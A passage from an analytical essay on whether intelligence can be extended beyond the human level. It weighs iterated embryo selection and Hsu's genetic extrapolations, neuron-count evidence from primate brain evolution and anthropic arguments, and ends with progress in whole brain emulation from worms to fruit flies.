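1. Technicians take cells from a varied group of donors, turn them into stem cells, and turn those into eggs and sperm.
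2. They fertilize the eggs, score the embryos and keep the best.
3. They make new stem cells from those embryos, and new eggs and sperm from the stem cells.
4. They cross the best embryos from different families and repeat the process.

Only embryos from the last round would become children. If each round selected the best of ten embryos and worked as well as the first, the gains would simply add up.

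| Rounds | Gain with b = 0.45 | Gain with a perfect score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 12 |
| 5 | 37 | 58 |
| 10 | 74 | 115 |

A gain of 115 IQ points is more than seven standard deviations, enough to put an average embryo above anyone now alive. But later rounds of selection would add less than the first.

The gain from each round of selection would shrink, partly because genetic variance falls. Some of the best variants end up in every embryo, and others, including useful ones, disappear by chance because each round has few parents. Each generation, a population loses a share of its variance by chance equal to about one divided by twice the number of parents. With ten parents the loss is about 5 percent a round, or less if technicians make sure that all the parents contribute equally. Over ten rounds, a 5 percent loss per round would reduce the total gain from 74 points to about 66. Technicians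 could reduce the loss further by using more parents, but then they could not select as strictly.

The loss of accuracy is probably more serious. Many variants in a polygenic score are only markers, which have no effect themselves but are usually inherited with a nearby variant that has one. Chromosomes exchange pieces whenever eggs or sperm form, whether in a body or a laboratory, so after several rounds some markers will have separated from the variants they stood for. Selection also favors any variant whose effect researchers have overestimated, because embryos that carry it get scores that are too high, and the predicted gain will then exceed the real one. The variants that the score measures well will be the first that all the embryos carry, so the remaining differences will be ones it measures badly.

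Comparing how scores perform in different populations gives some idea of how much this could matter, because markers and causes are correlated differently in people of different ancestry. Herasight built its score from data on people of European ancestry. The score kept about 66 percent of its effect among African American children and 59 percent among East Asian American children, though the second figure comes from only 136 children. Nobody has measured the decline over rounds of embryo selection. If the coefficient fell by 15 percent each round, that and the lost variance would together reduce the total after ten rounds to about 37 points, half of the simple sum.

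Breeders of plants and animals avoid this problem by measuring each new generation and updating their estimates. Iterated embryo selection doesn't allow this, because nobody can measure an embryo's intelligence.

The method also depends on making usable eggs from stem cells, which has been done in mice but not yet in people. *The first early human eggs from stem cells* (Conception, 2026) recounts how a team led by Katsuhiko Hayashi turned mouse skin cells into stem cells and then into usable eggs in 2016. The resulting pups were healthy and had healthy pups of their own. In June 2026 Conception, a startup in California, announced that it had made early human egg cells from blood cells. It turned the blood cells into stem cells and grew those into miniature ovaries, where the future eggs began meiosis, the division that reshuffles the chromosomes and halves their number. The company has not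 yet grown these eggs to maturity. *US startup creates human egg cells from stem cells* (Raj, 2026) reports that its chief executive said a lot of work remained before any clinical trial and told a woman who asked about freezing her eggs that it was probably still a good idea.

A team in Oregon took a different route, replacing the nuclei of donated eggs with nuclei from skin cells, removing half the chromosomes and fertilizing the result, according to Observador's *Cientistas avançam no tratamento da infertilidade criando óvulos artificiais* (2025). About ten embryos developed for several days, but the embryos in the study had numerous abnormalities. One of the researchers expected it to take at least another ten years before the work could help patients.

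Patients need only one good egg, but iterated selection also needs sperm, and the whole cycle has to work many times in a row without damage building up. Gwern called iterated selection distant and noted that progress in this field follows no clear trend to extrapolate. The recent results make the method more likely to work eventually, but they don't show that it will work soon.

### Hsu's hundred standard deviations

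Suppose that all these practical problems were solved. How far could selection go before it ran out of variants? Hsu, a physicist who also co-founded the embryo-testing company Genomic Prediction, argued that people already carry enough variants between them to produce someone about 100 SDs above the average. The calculation is short:

1. Intelligence depends on a large number N of variants, perhaps 10,000, each with about the same small effect.
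2. The effects add up.
3. The SD of the population then corresponds to about √N variants, or 100.
4. A person with all the helpful versions would have on the order of N more of them than average, and N / √N = √N, or 100 SDs.

By this count, the mathematician John von Neumann, whom Hsu places about six SDs above the mean, would have had roughly 600 more helpful versions than the average person. He would still have lacked thousands of others.

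Hsu left out the frequency of the variants for simplicity, but it makes a large difference. If half of all copies are the helpful version, the average person has 5,000 of them and the SD is 50, so there are 5,000 / 50 = 100 SDs to gain and Hsu's answer is exactly right. Hsu thinks, however, that most of the relevant variants are uncommon versions that slightly lower intelligence. Elsewhere in the same paper he uses a toy model with 10,000 variants in which each harmful version has a frequency of 10 percent. The average person then has 9,000 helpful versions and 1,000 harmful ones. The SD is

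√(10,000 × 0.1 × 0.9) = 30

and replacing all 1,000 harmful versions would bring 1,000 / 30, or about 33 SDs. In general, for a harmful version of frequency p, the maximum is √(Np / (1 − p)). If one counts both copies of each gene, since people have two, it rises to about 47.

The calculation also treats all variation in intelligence as genetic. If only half of the variance is additive and genetic, as in the table of embryo gains, one genetic SD equals only 0.71 of an ordinary SD, and the 33 SDs become about 24, or roughly 350 IQ points. The maximum would be lower still if the variants had unequal effects.

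This is much less than 100 SDs but still a great deal. On the same assumptions, matching the top of the human range by genes alone would require replacing about 255 of the average person's 1,000 harmful versions. Hsu's conclusion that far more intelligent people are genetically possible therefore depends on whether the effects keep adding up, not on the figure of 100.

The same numbers give an idea of what genome editing could do. Editing changes an embryo's DNA directly, so the gain doesn't depend on how many embryos a couple has. Hsu roughly estimated from a small sample that about 40 variants correspond to one SD of intelligence, which would make one correct edit worth a little under 0.4 IQ points. The estimate is shaky because the statistical noise was larger than the signal. On this estimate, choosing the best of ten embryos would give about the same gain as 20 correct edits, and a gain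 of six SDs would take about 240.

Nobody can yet safely edit embryos for intelligence. Gwern explains that editing has to change the variant that causes the effect, whereas selection can rely on a marker, and researchers mostly don't know which variants are causal. Each edit can also damage the genome elsewhere, and the methods available when Gwern wrote could make only a few different edits. Building a whole genome from scratch would remove the limit on the number of changes, but Gwern put the cost at about a billion dollars and did not expect it for more than fifteen years.

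### Whether the effects keep adding up

Decent evidence suggests that gene effects on intelligence add together among people alive today. The similarity between relatives' IQs is roughly proportional to the share of genes they have in common. Breeders of cattle and maize also make good predictions with models that simply add gene effects together. Hsu explains how this could happen even if the underlying biology is complex. Two rare variants might interact strongly, but if each has a frequency of 10 percent, few people carry both, so the interaction contributes little to the differences between people.

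That explanation shows why adding up the effects of variants works within the normal range, but it is weaker support for extrapolating far beyond it. In Hsu's toy model, nearly everyone has between 900 and 1,100 harmful variants. Researchers can measure a variant's effect only in people within that range, while the best possible genome would have no harmful variants. If removing each one raised intelligence slightly less than removing the one before, the curve would look straight between 900 and 1,100 but could still flatten out well before zero.

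Hsu replies that breeders have already gone this far, as with high-oil maize and the farm hen. These cases show that large extrapolations can come true, and they are the best evidence on Hsu's side. But the maize breeders measured the oil in every generation and selected from what they found, so they never had to predict what would happen 40 SDs away using estimates from the original plants. Somebody designing a human genome would have to make that kind of prediction. There is also little reason to think that a brain, whose parts have to work together, responds to selection as simply as the oil in a kernel.

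The evidence is probably good enough to expect gains of a few standard deviations, because that is only modestly beyond the range researchers have studied. It's too weak to support a prediction of 24 standard deviations, let alone 100.

### Hidden costs

Variants that raise intelligence may also do harm. Turkheimer, in *The New Eugenics Companies*, points out that farmers who select for one trait always end up selecting for others, some of them undesirable or even deadly. The guppies bred for large brains, for example, had smaller guts. According to Gusev, the variants associated with higher IQ in people overlap somewhat with those associated with autism (a genetic correlation of 0.21) and lower conscientiousness (−0.25). Years of education has a genetic correlation of 0.28 with bipolar disorder, and Gusev calculated that choosing the best of ten embryos for education could raise the child's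 risk of the disorder by a factor of about 1.4.

Herasight's researchers looked for such costs and found mostly benefits. Among more than 5,000 American children, those with higher cognitive scores had fewer symptoms of attention deficit disorder, fewer psychotic-like symptoms, and no more autistic traits than others. But this comparison was between families, so some of the benefits may come from growing up in better circumstances. The researchers say the results mainly indicate the direction of the effects. The data also cover only the normal range, and a trade-off too small to notice at half an SD might be serious at ten SDs.

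Parents could reduce the known risks by selecting on several traits at once, which Gwern considers better in every respect than selecting on intelligence alone. Astral Codex Ten's *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection* describes two companies that already combine many disease risks into a single measure of health. Such selection protects a child only against problems that someone has measured and has a score for.

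Evolution gives another reason to suspect hidden drawbacks, since one might expect natural selection to have long ago made universal any variant that only raised intelligence. This argument is good for variants with large effects but much weaker for those in Hsu's model, each of which is worth about a third of an IQ point. Selection on so small a difference is very weak, and chance can easily outweigh it, while new mutations keep adding harmful versions. Some drawbacks may also have stopped mattering. A brain that needed slightly more food would have been a disadvantage in a famine but makes little difference where food is plentiful.

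So the variants are probably a mixture. Some would be defects that selection hasn't yet removed, which could be replaced with no downside, and others would be trade-offs. Nobody knows the proportions, and they matter more the larger the gain sought, because a small gain can come from replacing the defects alone.

### What an IQ of 1,000 would mean

A gain of 100 SDs would correspond to an IQ of 1,600, and the corrected figure of 24 SDs to an IQ of about 460. IQ is only a rank, so IQs of 460, 1,000 and 1,600 have no defined meaning. No population is large enough to contain anyone even ten SDs above the mean.

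This is a fair objection to the numbers but not to the idea behind them. Hsu also makes his claim without IQ, saying that there could be people as far beyond von Neumann as von Neumann was beyond a normal person. That is vague too, but one could roughly check it by looking at what such people could do, such as how quickly they solved problems that no one else had been able to solve. In maize, a gain in SDs can be converted into a multiple of the oil content, but no one can convert 24 SDs of intelligence into a multiple of some real ability. The multiple could be large, or the later SDs might add very little.

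The objection hardly matters for a step slightly above the human level. A person who outperformed everyone else alive on a wide range of difficult problems would be more intelligent than any of them, whatever number was assigned to the difference.

### The time it takes to grow up

Even if all the biology worked, the selected children would still have to grow up. Gwern suggested that iterated embryo selection might raise a trait enormously in perhaps a year, because only the last round would have to produce a baby. But the babies from that round would need about 25 years to become researchers, the same as anyone else.

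Checking the results would be slow too. Herasight's second sample consisted of children aged nine and ten, and IQ at that age is only a rough guide to adult ability. If the score had become less accurate over the laboratory rounds, or if one of the selected variants caused a disease, nobody would find out until the first children were at least that old. A cautious program would wait for those results before continuing. Chalmers's timescale of decades leaves time for two or three attempts, and each would need people willing to have children from the selected embryos without knowing how those children would turn out.

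## The enlargement of the primate brain

Only evolution has taken a general intelligence far beyond its starting level. The ancestors of humans and chimpanzees separated about six million years ago, and the human brain is now three to four times as large as the chimpanzee's. Evolution is too slow to produce a result within decades, but it provides the best available evidence on how much a larger brain adds to intelligence, and on whether human intelligence comes from having more brain or a differently organized one.

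### Counting neurons

Researchers long compared brains by volume, assuming that a large mammalian brain is a small one with more of the same cells. *Cellular scaling rules for the brain of afrotherians* explains why this is misleading: the relation between a brain's mass and its number of neurons differs from one group of mammals to another. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel helped to develop a way of counting the neurons, called the isotropic fractionator, which amounts to turning the brain into soup:

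1. Researchers cut the brain into pieces and grind each piece in detergent, which breaks open the cells but leaves their nuclei whole.
2. They stain the nuclei, mix the liquid thoroughly, count the nuclei in a few tiny samples and scale up to the full volume. One nucleus means one cell.
3. They add an antibody that marks the nuclei of neurons, which tells them what fraction of the cells are neurons.

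According to *All brains are made of this*, the results are similar to those from the older method of counting cells in thin slices.

Brain mass increases less steeply with the number of neurons in primates than in other mammals. According to *Cellular Composition of the Brain of a Northern Minke Whale* (Avelino‐de‐Souza, Patzke and colleagues, 2025), it grows as the number of neurons to the power 1.13 in primates and 1.29 in other mammals taken together, including rodents. A primate brain with ten times as many neurons is therefore 13 or 14 times as heavy, while a rodent brain with ten times as many is almost 20 times as heavy. The difference arises because neurons in other mammals get larger as they become more numerous, while those in primates mostly do not.

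The capybara, a very large rodent, and the rhesus macaque have brains of similar mass, and Herculano-Houzel's group has counted the neurons in both. The last row of the table shows what the power laws predict for each brain if it were enlarged to about the mass of a human one.

| | Capybara | Rhesus macaque |
|---|---|---|
| Brain mass | 76 g | 87 g |
| Neurons | 1.6 billion | 6.4 billion |
| Neurons if enlarged to 1,500 g | 16 billion | 79 billion |

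A macaque brain has four times as many neurons as a capybara brain before enlargement and five times as many after it. A brain built like a capybara's would need to weigh about 13 kilograms to hold the 86 billion neurons of a human brain. The number of neurons gained from added mass therefore depends on the brain's design.

The human count of 86 billion neurons is also close to the 79 billion that comes from enlarging a macaque. This is not a fully independent test, since the data behind the primate rule include human brains, but the agreement fits the conclusion of *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution as a consequence of concerted and mosaic* that the human brain is "not extraordinary within primates". It follows the same rules as other primate brains and has the most neurons.

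Whales are the hardest case for the view that intelligence depends on brain mass. The minke whale's brain weighed 2.7 kilograms, yet its cerebral cortex, the outer part most involved in reasoning and planning, had only 3.2 billion neurons, compared with 16 billion in people. Earlier estimates from thin slices were 12.8 billion for this species and over 37 billion for pilot whales, which would be more than twice the human number. Avelino‐de‐Souza and colleagues suspect that the slices sampled too little tissue. Their own count comes from half of one animal's brain, but it covers all of that half, so it is probably the better figure. They have a stake in the answer, since one of them, Herculano-Houzel, has long argued that the number of cortical neurons is the best predictor of cognitive ability.

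That claim depends on counting only cortical neurons. The minke whale had 57 billion neurons, but 54 billion of them were in the cerebellum, a region best known for coordinating movement. *The significance of the subplate for evolution and developmental plasticity* says that people have about three times as many neurons as gorillas and orangutans, which means that the whale has roughly twice as many as a gorilla. Yet minke whales aren't considered twice as intelligent as gorillas. In the cortex, people have about twice as many neurons as gorillas and five times as many as the whale, which at least puts the three in the right order of intelligence. But if it matters where the neurons are, the brain's organization is already part of the explanation.

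### Evidence of reorganization

Neuron counts also don't measure how neurons connect. Geneticists have found several genes that exist only in the human lineage and affect the growing cortex. One of them, *ARHGAP11B*, arose as a partial copy of an older gene. Its main effect is to add more of the same tissue, and marmoset fetuses given the gene developed a larger and more folded cortex. Another, *SRGAP2C*, changes the wiring by slowing the maturing of synapses, the contacts between neurons, and letting each neuron form more of them. Brain scans also show that the arcuate fasciculus, a bundle of fibers that connects areas important for language, reaches much further into the temporal lobe in people than in chimpanzees.

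In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that most of the difference between humans and chimpanzees is "almost certainly algorithmic". He reasoned that selection can change the size of an organ quickly, so if quadrupling the brain of *Australopithecus*, an early relative of humans, had been enough to make a human, humans would have evolved much sooner.

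The guppies bred for larger brains confirm the first part. But another explanation for the delay is that our ancestors could not have fed a larger brain. *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution* suggests that a shortage of energy limits the number of neurons in other great apes, and that human ancestors somehow overcame this limit. Herculano-Houzel has proposed that they did so by cooking, which makes more of the energy in food available. The slow growth of the brain is therefore weak evidence that new algorithms were needed. The genes and the wiring are better evidence, though they don't show how much of the difference each change explains.

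### How much culture explains

Humans, unlike chimpanzees, have landed on the Moon, but no individual could have done it alone. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argued in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015) that our species owes its achievements mainly to accumulated culture. People copy skills from one another, improve them slightly and pass them on, until a group knows far more than any member could work out alone. Henrich's examples include European explorers who starved in places where local people lived comfortably. The explorers had normal brains but hadn't learned how to find or prepare the local food.

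Some experimental evidence supports this. In 2007 Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave the same tests to 105 children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. The children did about as well as the chimpanzees at tasks involving space, quantity and cause, but far better at learning from others. However, a toddler's brain is years from maturity, and an adult would beat a chimpanzee at all of these tasks. The adult's advantage could itself come from culture, and it's hard to see how anyone could ethically run an experiment to separate the effects of culture from those of brain maturity.

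If Henrich is right, comparing the achievements of humans and chimpanzees exaggerates the benefit of a larger brain, and the gain may be impossible to repeat. Yudkowsky set out this second objection at length. Once a species can pass on knowledge, it has crossed a threshold, and larger brains will not take it across that threshold again.

Yudkowsky had two main replies. First, he argued that culture needs a brain able to absorb it, since chimpanzees that could transfer skills directly from brain to brain would probably still never understand linear algebra. Second, he argued that people may be barely past the threshold for sharing knowledge, since they rely on slow speech and years of schooling, whereas AI systems could copy what they know. He conceded that the first 1 percent of sharing might be worth more than the other 99, but pointed out that the printing press came long after speech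 and seems to have brought larger returns. This is a fair point against the idea that all the gains from sharing are in the past, but it does not show that a better brain on its own would produce a comparable gain.

Chalmers answered a similar objection by saying that if culture is crucial to intelligence, designers can build it in, for example by placing an AI among other intelligent systems. This is a reasonable defence of the extension premise, which doesn't require the machine to start from nothing. But it changes what one has to extend, because a group of minds and its stock of knowledge may matter more than the capacity of each mind.

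### Brain size and IQ

Among living people, those with larger brains do slightly better on intelligence tests. The first study to use magnetic resonance imaging reported a correlation of 0.51, but in only 40 college students. *Are Bigger Brains Smarter?* (Nave, Jung and colleagues, 2018) points out that the estimates fell as the samples grew. *Of differing methods, disputed estimates and discordant interpretations* (Pietschnig, Gerdesmann and colleagues, 2022) combined 194 samples totaling more than 26,000 people and found a correlation of 0.24. Many other defensible analyses of the data gave correlations from 0.10 to 0.37, most of them no higher than 0.26.

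The largest single samples agree fairly well. In *Structural brain imaging correlates of general intelligence in UK Biobank*, Cox, Ritchie and colleagues (2019) found a correlation of 0.276 between brain volume and a common factor from four tests. Nave and colleagues had found only 0.19 in 13,608 people from the same database, but they used the short reasoning test that Herasight used for its embryo scores. Correcting for that test's reliability raises the figure to about 0.24.

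With a correlation of 0.276, people whose brains are one SD larger than average score about 4 IQ points higher on average. Brain volume accounts for less than 8 percent of the variation in intelligence. Size can still have a large effect, because a correlation depends on how much else varies, and people's brains differ rather little in size and differ in many other ways. In the sample of Cox and colleagues, one SD was only about 9.5 percent of the average volume. Doubling the average brain would increase its volume by more than ten SDs, and if each SD added 4 points, the gain would be over 40 points.

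That number shows that a large increase in brain size could have a large effect on intelligence even if the two are only weakly correlated within a species. It is not a forecast, for the same reason that Hsu's extrapolation to 24 or 100 SDs is unreliable.

Sex differences are a reason to doubt even the 4 points. Men's brains are about 1.4 SDs larger than women's, so from the correlation we would expect men to score almost 6 points higher, but the average difference is very small or absent. *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences* suggests that other features of the brain make up for the difference in size. Volume is a poor guide to the number of neurons when comparing rodents with primates, and it may also be a poor guide within a species.

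The correlation also does not by itself show that larger brains cause higher scores, since good nutrition in childhood could improve both. Some researchers have tried to get around this with Mendelian randomization, which treats the gene variants people happen to inherit as a natural experiment. If variants that enlarge the brain are also associated with higher scores, upbringing is a less likely explanation. *The bidirectional effects between cognitive ability and brain morphology* reports an effect of 0.22 for the volume inside the skull, close to the ordinary correlation. *Deciphering the influence of socioeconomic status on brain structure* also reports a positive effect, but it varied a good deal from one variant to another, as one would expect if some variants improve the brain in ways other than enlarging it. On balance, brain size probably has a real but modest effect on scores within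 the normal range.

Finer measurements don't point to one decisive region either. In *Brain maps of general cognitive functioning*, Moodie, Buchanan and colleagues (2025) mapped measures including volume, thickness and folding across the cortex in 38,379 people. Their associations with intelligence were weak at every point, ranging from −0.12 to 0.17.

### What limits a biological brain

A brain much larger than ours would face several physical difficulties, the first of which is its need for more energy. The human brain is about 2 percent of the body's mass but uses about 20 percent of its energy. That is about 20 watts, or 400 kilocalories a day, so a brain twice the size would require roughly one extra meal a day. Needing that much more food could be fatal for a forager, but it would be a minor expense for someone who can easily buy food.

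Birth is a stricter limit, because a baby's head has to pass through the pelvis. Yudkowsky doubted that humans have reached this limit, since some people have unusually large heads and Neanderthals may have had larger brains than ours. Surgical delivery also relaxes the limit.

Heat is unlikely to prevent a modest enlargement of the brain. A brain that doubles in length, width and height produces about eight times as much heat but has only four times the surface, though blood carries most of the heat away. Some biologists think whales evolved large brains partly to keep their neurons warm in cold water. If so, a large brain is not necessarily a sign of selection for intelligence.

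Signal delay and wiring are harder to escape, and each makes the other worse. A signal takes something like ten milliseconds to cross a human brain, and longer in a bigger one. Thicker fibers can compensate, but in the insulated fibers that carry signals over long distances, speed is roughly proportional to diameter, so doubling the speed takes about four times the cross-section. Adding neurons also adds connections. If every neuron were connected to every other, doubling their number would quadruple the wiring. Real brains avoid this by keeping most connections short. Even so, the white matter, which consists mainly of long fibers, grows faster than the gray matter that holds most of the neurons, so at some point a larger brain adds mostly wiring. In the minke whale, white matter made up 44 percent of the cortex by mass.

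An artificial system has no birth canal and doesn't have to forage. It does need electricity and cooling, but its owners can supply thousands of times what a brain uses, so these limits are mainly a matter of cost. The limit on brains most likely to constrain an artificial system too is the difficulty of moving information between distant parts, unless its designers can divide the work so that the parts seldom need to communicate. Light in an optical fiber crosses a hundred-meter building in half a microsecond, about 20,000 times faster than a signal crosses a brain. But a processor that carries out two billion steps a second completes a thousand of them in that time. A neuron fires at most a few hundred times a second, so it might fire only once or twice while a signal crosses the brain. Communication delays are therefore longer in the machine than in the brain, relative to how fast each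 one's components work.

### Whether evolution met diminishing returns

Yudkowsky argued that human evolution is evidence against one reason to doubt that intelligence is extendible, namely that each improvement might be much harder than the last. By his dates, it took about 3.2 million years to get from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus* and only 1.8 million to get from there to *Homo sapiens*. If returns had been falling sharply, we would expect the second step to have taken far longer. Our ancestors also needed only about four times as much brain, along with better algorithms, rather than a hundred times as much.

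His more original argument concerns energy. A mutation might let the brain do the same thinking with fewer neurons. If extra thinking brought little benefit, selection would then favor a smaller brain, and the saved energy would go elsewhere, perhaps to the immune system. Brains grew instead, so extra thinking must have brought enough benefit to justify the energy it used. Economists call this pattern the Jevons paradox. When lighting becomes more efficient, for example, people may buy so much more of it that they spend more in total.

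Yudkowsky also argued from population genetics that evolution would have stalled if later improvements to the brain had brought only tiny advantages, because most of them would have disappeared by chance. A new mutation that raises its carriers' fitness by a small fraction *s* has only about a 2*s* chance of spreading through the whole population, and takes roughly 2 ln(*N*)/*s* generations to do so, where *N* is the population size. With an advantage of 3 percent in a population of 500,000, that is about 875 generations.

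These arguments are good against the claim that intelligence always requires exponentially more hardware, but weaker as support for rapid extension beyond the human level. Selection for intelligence probably became stronger as our ancestors came to depend on it, so steady progress may have required increasing selection pressure. Yudkowsky accepted this but replied that each mutation must still have brought a worthwhile advantage. That advantage was reproductive, however, and if people compete for mates or status by being slightly cleverer than their neighbors, a tiny gain in ability can bring a large reward. A machine trying to design a better machine gets no such reward. Yudkowsky acknowledged this too, but thought that only a rather contrived reading of the evidence would imply diminishing returns.

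The recent record is less favorable to the idea that intelligence is extendible. If Neanderthals had brains at least as large as ours, and brains have not grown lately, the returns on size may have leveled off. Yudkowsky conceded that this was plausible. Larger brains may have stopped adding much intelligence, or greater intelligence may have stopped leading to more children. Only the first would count against extending intelligence, and fossils can't show which happened.

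Yudkowsky also argued that if returns had diminished, other species should have been catching up, whereas humans are far ahead. But a species intelligent enough to ask the question might have no rivals for another reason. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, point out that humans have occupied the niche for tool users and that every other hominid is extinct.

### Why observers always find that evolution succeeded

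Shulman and Bostrom were mainly concerned with a more general problem. Intelligent beings will find that evolution produced them whether intelligence evolves on most planets with life or on only one in 10^1000. The mere fact that evolution produced human intelligence therefore can't show that it was easy. The same goes for the enlargement of the primate brain, because planets where brains stopped growing at the level of a monkey have no one who could report it.

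This objection does not apply to intelligence outside our own ancestry, because intelligent observers are bound to find intelligence among their ancestors but not necessarily anywhere else. Octopuses use tools and have good memories, although their last common ancestor with humans was a tiny wormlike animal that lived at least 560 million years ago. Crows and elephants also evolved intelligence separately. So it was probably not very hard to get from a simple nervous system to a fairly clever animal.

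The timing of evolutionary steps provides evidence about how improbable the later part of human evolution was. If many people each had an hour to pick several locks in a row, and some of the locks would normally take days or years, almost everyone would fail. Among the few who succeeded, the hard locks would have taken about equal shares of the hour, however different their difficulty, because only people who were lucky with all of them would have finished. If human evolution included several steps this improbable, they should likewise be spread across the billions of years in which Earth has been habitable. Two of them are very unlikely to fall within the last six million years, the period since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that at most one such step occurred in that time.

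This reasoning assumes that we should think of ourselves as a random sample of observers. Under a rival principle, the self-indication assumption, we should also favor theories on which more observers like us exist. This makes it overwhelmingly probable that intelligence evolves easily, almost regardless of the biological evidence. Chalmers is fairly sympathetic to the principle. Others will think it a poor basis for a conclusion about biology because it makes the biological evidence nearly irrelevant.

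Even on the more cautious approach, then, the growth of the primate brain probably did not require a long run of extraordinary luck, though luck may have played a part much earlier. Shulman's talk *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?* raised the possibility that the basic architecture of nervous systems was an improbable find that happens to scale well. Octopuses, crows and people all inherited their neurons from the same distant ancestor, so the fact that they evolved intelligence separately can't rule this out. In that case brains would be extendible because of something unusual about neurons, and an artificial design that reached the human level by another route might not share it. Shulman and Bostrom illustrate this risk with chess programs, which play better than any human but use algorithms that are not easy to adapt to anything else.

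## Whole brain emulation

Whole brain emulation would simulate an existing human brain on a computer, reusing the design that evolution produced. If neurons scale well because of an improbable discovery by evolution, engineers would get the benefit without having to repeat the discovery. But the emulation would start out only as intelligent as the person it was copied from, and it isn't obvious how anyone would make it more intelligent.

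### How to copy a brain

Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, turned the idea into a technical roadmap. Their report followed a workshop in Oxford in May 2007, where, according to *Brain emulation roadmap*, experts on neuroscience, scanning and computing discussed what would have to happen before emulation became feasible. With today's methods the procedure would go roughly like this:

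1. Preserve the brain. Technicians treat it with chemicals that fix its structure in place.
2. Scan it. They cut it into slices some tens of nanometers thick and photograph each slice with an electron microscope. A human brain 15 centimeters long would make about five million slices.
3. Trace the connections. Software follows each neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. The result is a connectome, a wiring diagram of which neurons connect to which.
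4. Assign behavior to each cell. Modelers give every neuron an equation for how it responds to incoming signals, and every synapse a strength and perhaps a rule for how experience changes it.
5. Run the simulation in a robotic or simulated body, which supplies sensations and carries out movements.

The fourth step may be the hardest. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) explains that electron microscope images show very little about the molecules that determine how strong a synapse is or how easily a neuron fires. A newer method, expansion microscopy, swells the tissue until the synapses are visible under a light microscope, and it preserves labels on the molecules. Researchers can also record neurons in a living animal and adjust the model until it matches the recordings. But nobody has yet recorded individual spikes, the pulses that neurons send,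 from more than 90 percent of the neurons in any animal at once. In a human brain, modelers would have to infer most neurons' behavior from their structure, which nobody knows how to do reliably.

Like Sandberg and Bostrom, Zanichelli and colleagues reserve "emulation" for a model that produces the right behavior by the same internal process as the brain. They call a model that only matches the outputs a simulation. Their example is a language model trained on someone's diary. It might imitate the writer's style and opinions well, but if asked about a childhood event that the diary never mentions, it would probably make something up. An emulation would remember the event, or report that it couldn't.

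### From the worm to the mouse

The roundworm *C. elegans* has only about 300 neurons, and researchers published its wiring diagram in 1986, after 15 years of work. OpenWorm, a volunteer project that began in 2011, combined the diagram with models of the worm's cells and body. The simulated worm can crawl, but unlike a real worm, it can't learn or find its way by smell or temperature. In the version that Zanichelli and colleagues describe, signals pass from the simulated neurons to the body but not back. A 2024 model called BAAIWorm connects the two in both directions and reproduces a realistic zigzag crawl and some simple sensory responses.

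Another 2024 project trained artificial neural networks on recordings from 284 worms. The networks could predict the worms' neural activity up to about 20 seconds ahead, but did not model the worms' bodies or sensory input.

Progress has been slow partly because the wiring diagram omits some of the signaling between neurons. In 2023 researchers stimulated the worm's neurons and measured how signals spread between 23,433 pairs of them. The signals often differed from predictions based on the wiring, because neurons also communicate through chemicals released outside the synapses. Skeptics still complain that there is no convincing digital worm, as the guide to the State of Brain Emulation Report acknowledges.

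The fruit fly has given better results. Its brain has about 140,000 neurons and 50 million synapses, and a complete wiring diagram came out in 2024. In the same year, Philip Shiu and colleagues published a simulation based on it, which Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, presents as the simplest possible version. Every neuron is a "leaky integrate-and-fire" unit, which adds up incoming signals, gradually loses the total and sends a spike when it reaches a threshold. All the neurons have the same settings. The strength of the connection from neuron *j* to neuron *i* is

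strength = w × A_ij

where A_ij is the number of synapses, with a minus sign if neuron *j* inhibits others, and w is a single constant for the whole brain, which the researchers found by trial and error.

This works surprisingly well. When the researchers activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons, it correctly predicted which other neurons respond to taste and which ones a fly needs to start feeding. Futurism's *Researchers Upload Fly's Brain to Matrix, Let It Control Virtual Body* puts the model's accuracy at 95 percent and Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026) puts it at 91, but either figure covers only a few simple behaviors.

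In March 2026 Eon Systems, the startup where Shiu works, connected a model of this kind to a simulated body. Digitaltoo's *La mosca virtual con cerebro real* (2026) explains the connection. Every 15 milliseconds, software converts events such as dust on the antennae into currents in the right sensory neurons and reads a few output neurons. Two of them control turning, one controls forward speed and one extends the mouthparts. The virtual fly walks, grooms itself and drinks. Its synapses never change, so it can't learn or form memories. A separate model supplies its vision. Because so few output neurons are used, the software that runs the body has to supply much of the detail of each movement. According to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*, Eon released the code for the brain, which was largely Shiu's published model, but not the new code that connects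 it to the body.

A second map covers a male fly's entire central nervous system, which has about 166,700 neurons according to *Fruit fly brain AI is real* (Popular AI, 2026). It includes the nerve cord, which carries signals between brain and body, so it should make movement easier to simulate. Hobbyists soon posted videos of the fly brain playing video games. Mineault examined several and found that most don't show a full loop from the senses to movement. The fly that plays the rhythm game Beat Saber was trained on one song, can't play others and makes little use of what it sees.

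The fly may also be an unusually easy case. Mineault points out that fly brains are much alike and that their wiring largely determines how they function, whereas much more in a mammal's cortex depends on what the animal has learned. The largest finished wiring map of mouse brain covers a cubic millimeter of visual cortex, about 0.2 percent of the whole brain. It has slightly fewer neurons than a fly's brain but ten times as many synapses, and people have checked only a small fraction of the neurons. Modelers have built detailed working simulations of mouse cortex, but they had to fill in much of the wiring using statistical rules.

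A mouse brain has about 70 million neurons. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, cites a 2023 estimate of $200 million to $300 million to image one and another $7 billion to $21 billion to have people correct the tracing. Zanichelli and colleagues report that better software has since cut the cost of correction to about that of imaging, at least for pieces of a cubic millimeter. If that holds for a whole brain, the total would be closer to half a billion dollars. The human brain has about 1,200 times as many neurons. The largest human sample is also about a cubic millimeter, and researchers have fully checked only 104 of its neurons.

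Eon hopes to emulate a mouse within two years, which looks far too optimistic when nobody has mapped even one percent of a mouse's brain. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* says a human emulation is likely a few decades away. In 2012 Chalmers allowed for much longer. He thought it more than likely that scientists would be able to simulate cells, connections and learning very well by 2100, and added a century for whatever structure remained and another for the body and its surroundings. Europe's Human Brain Project received roughly €1 billion from 2013, and several of its original goals proved harder than expected. Mapping, at least, is getting easier, as the cost per neuron has fallen from about $16,500 for the worm to about $100 for young zebrafish.

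### Likeness as a ceiling

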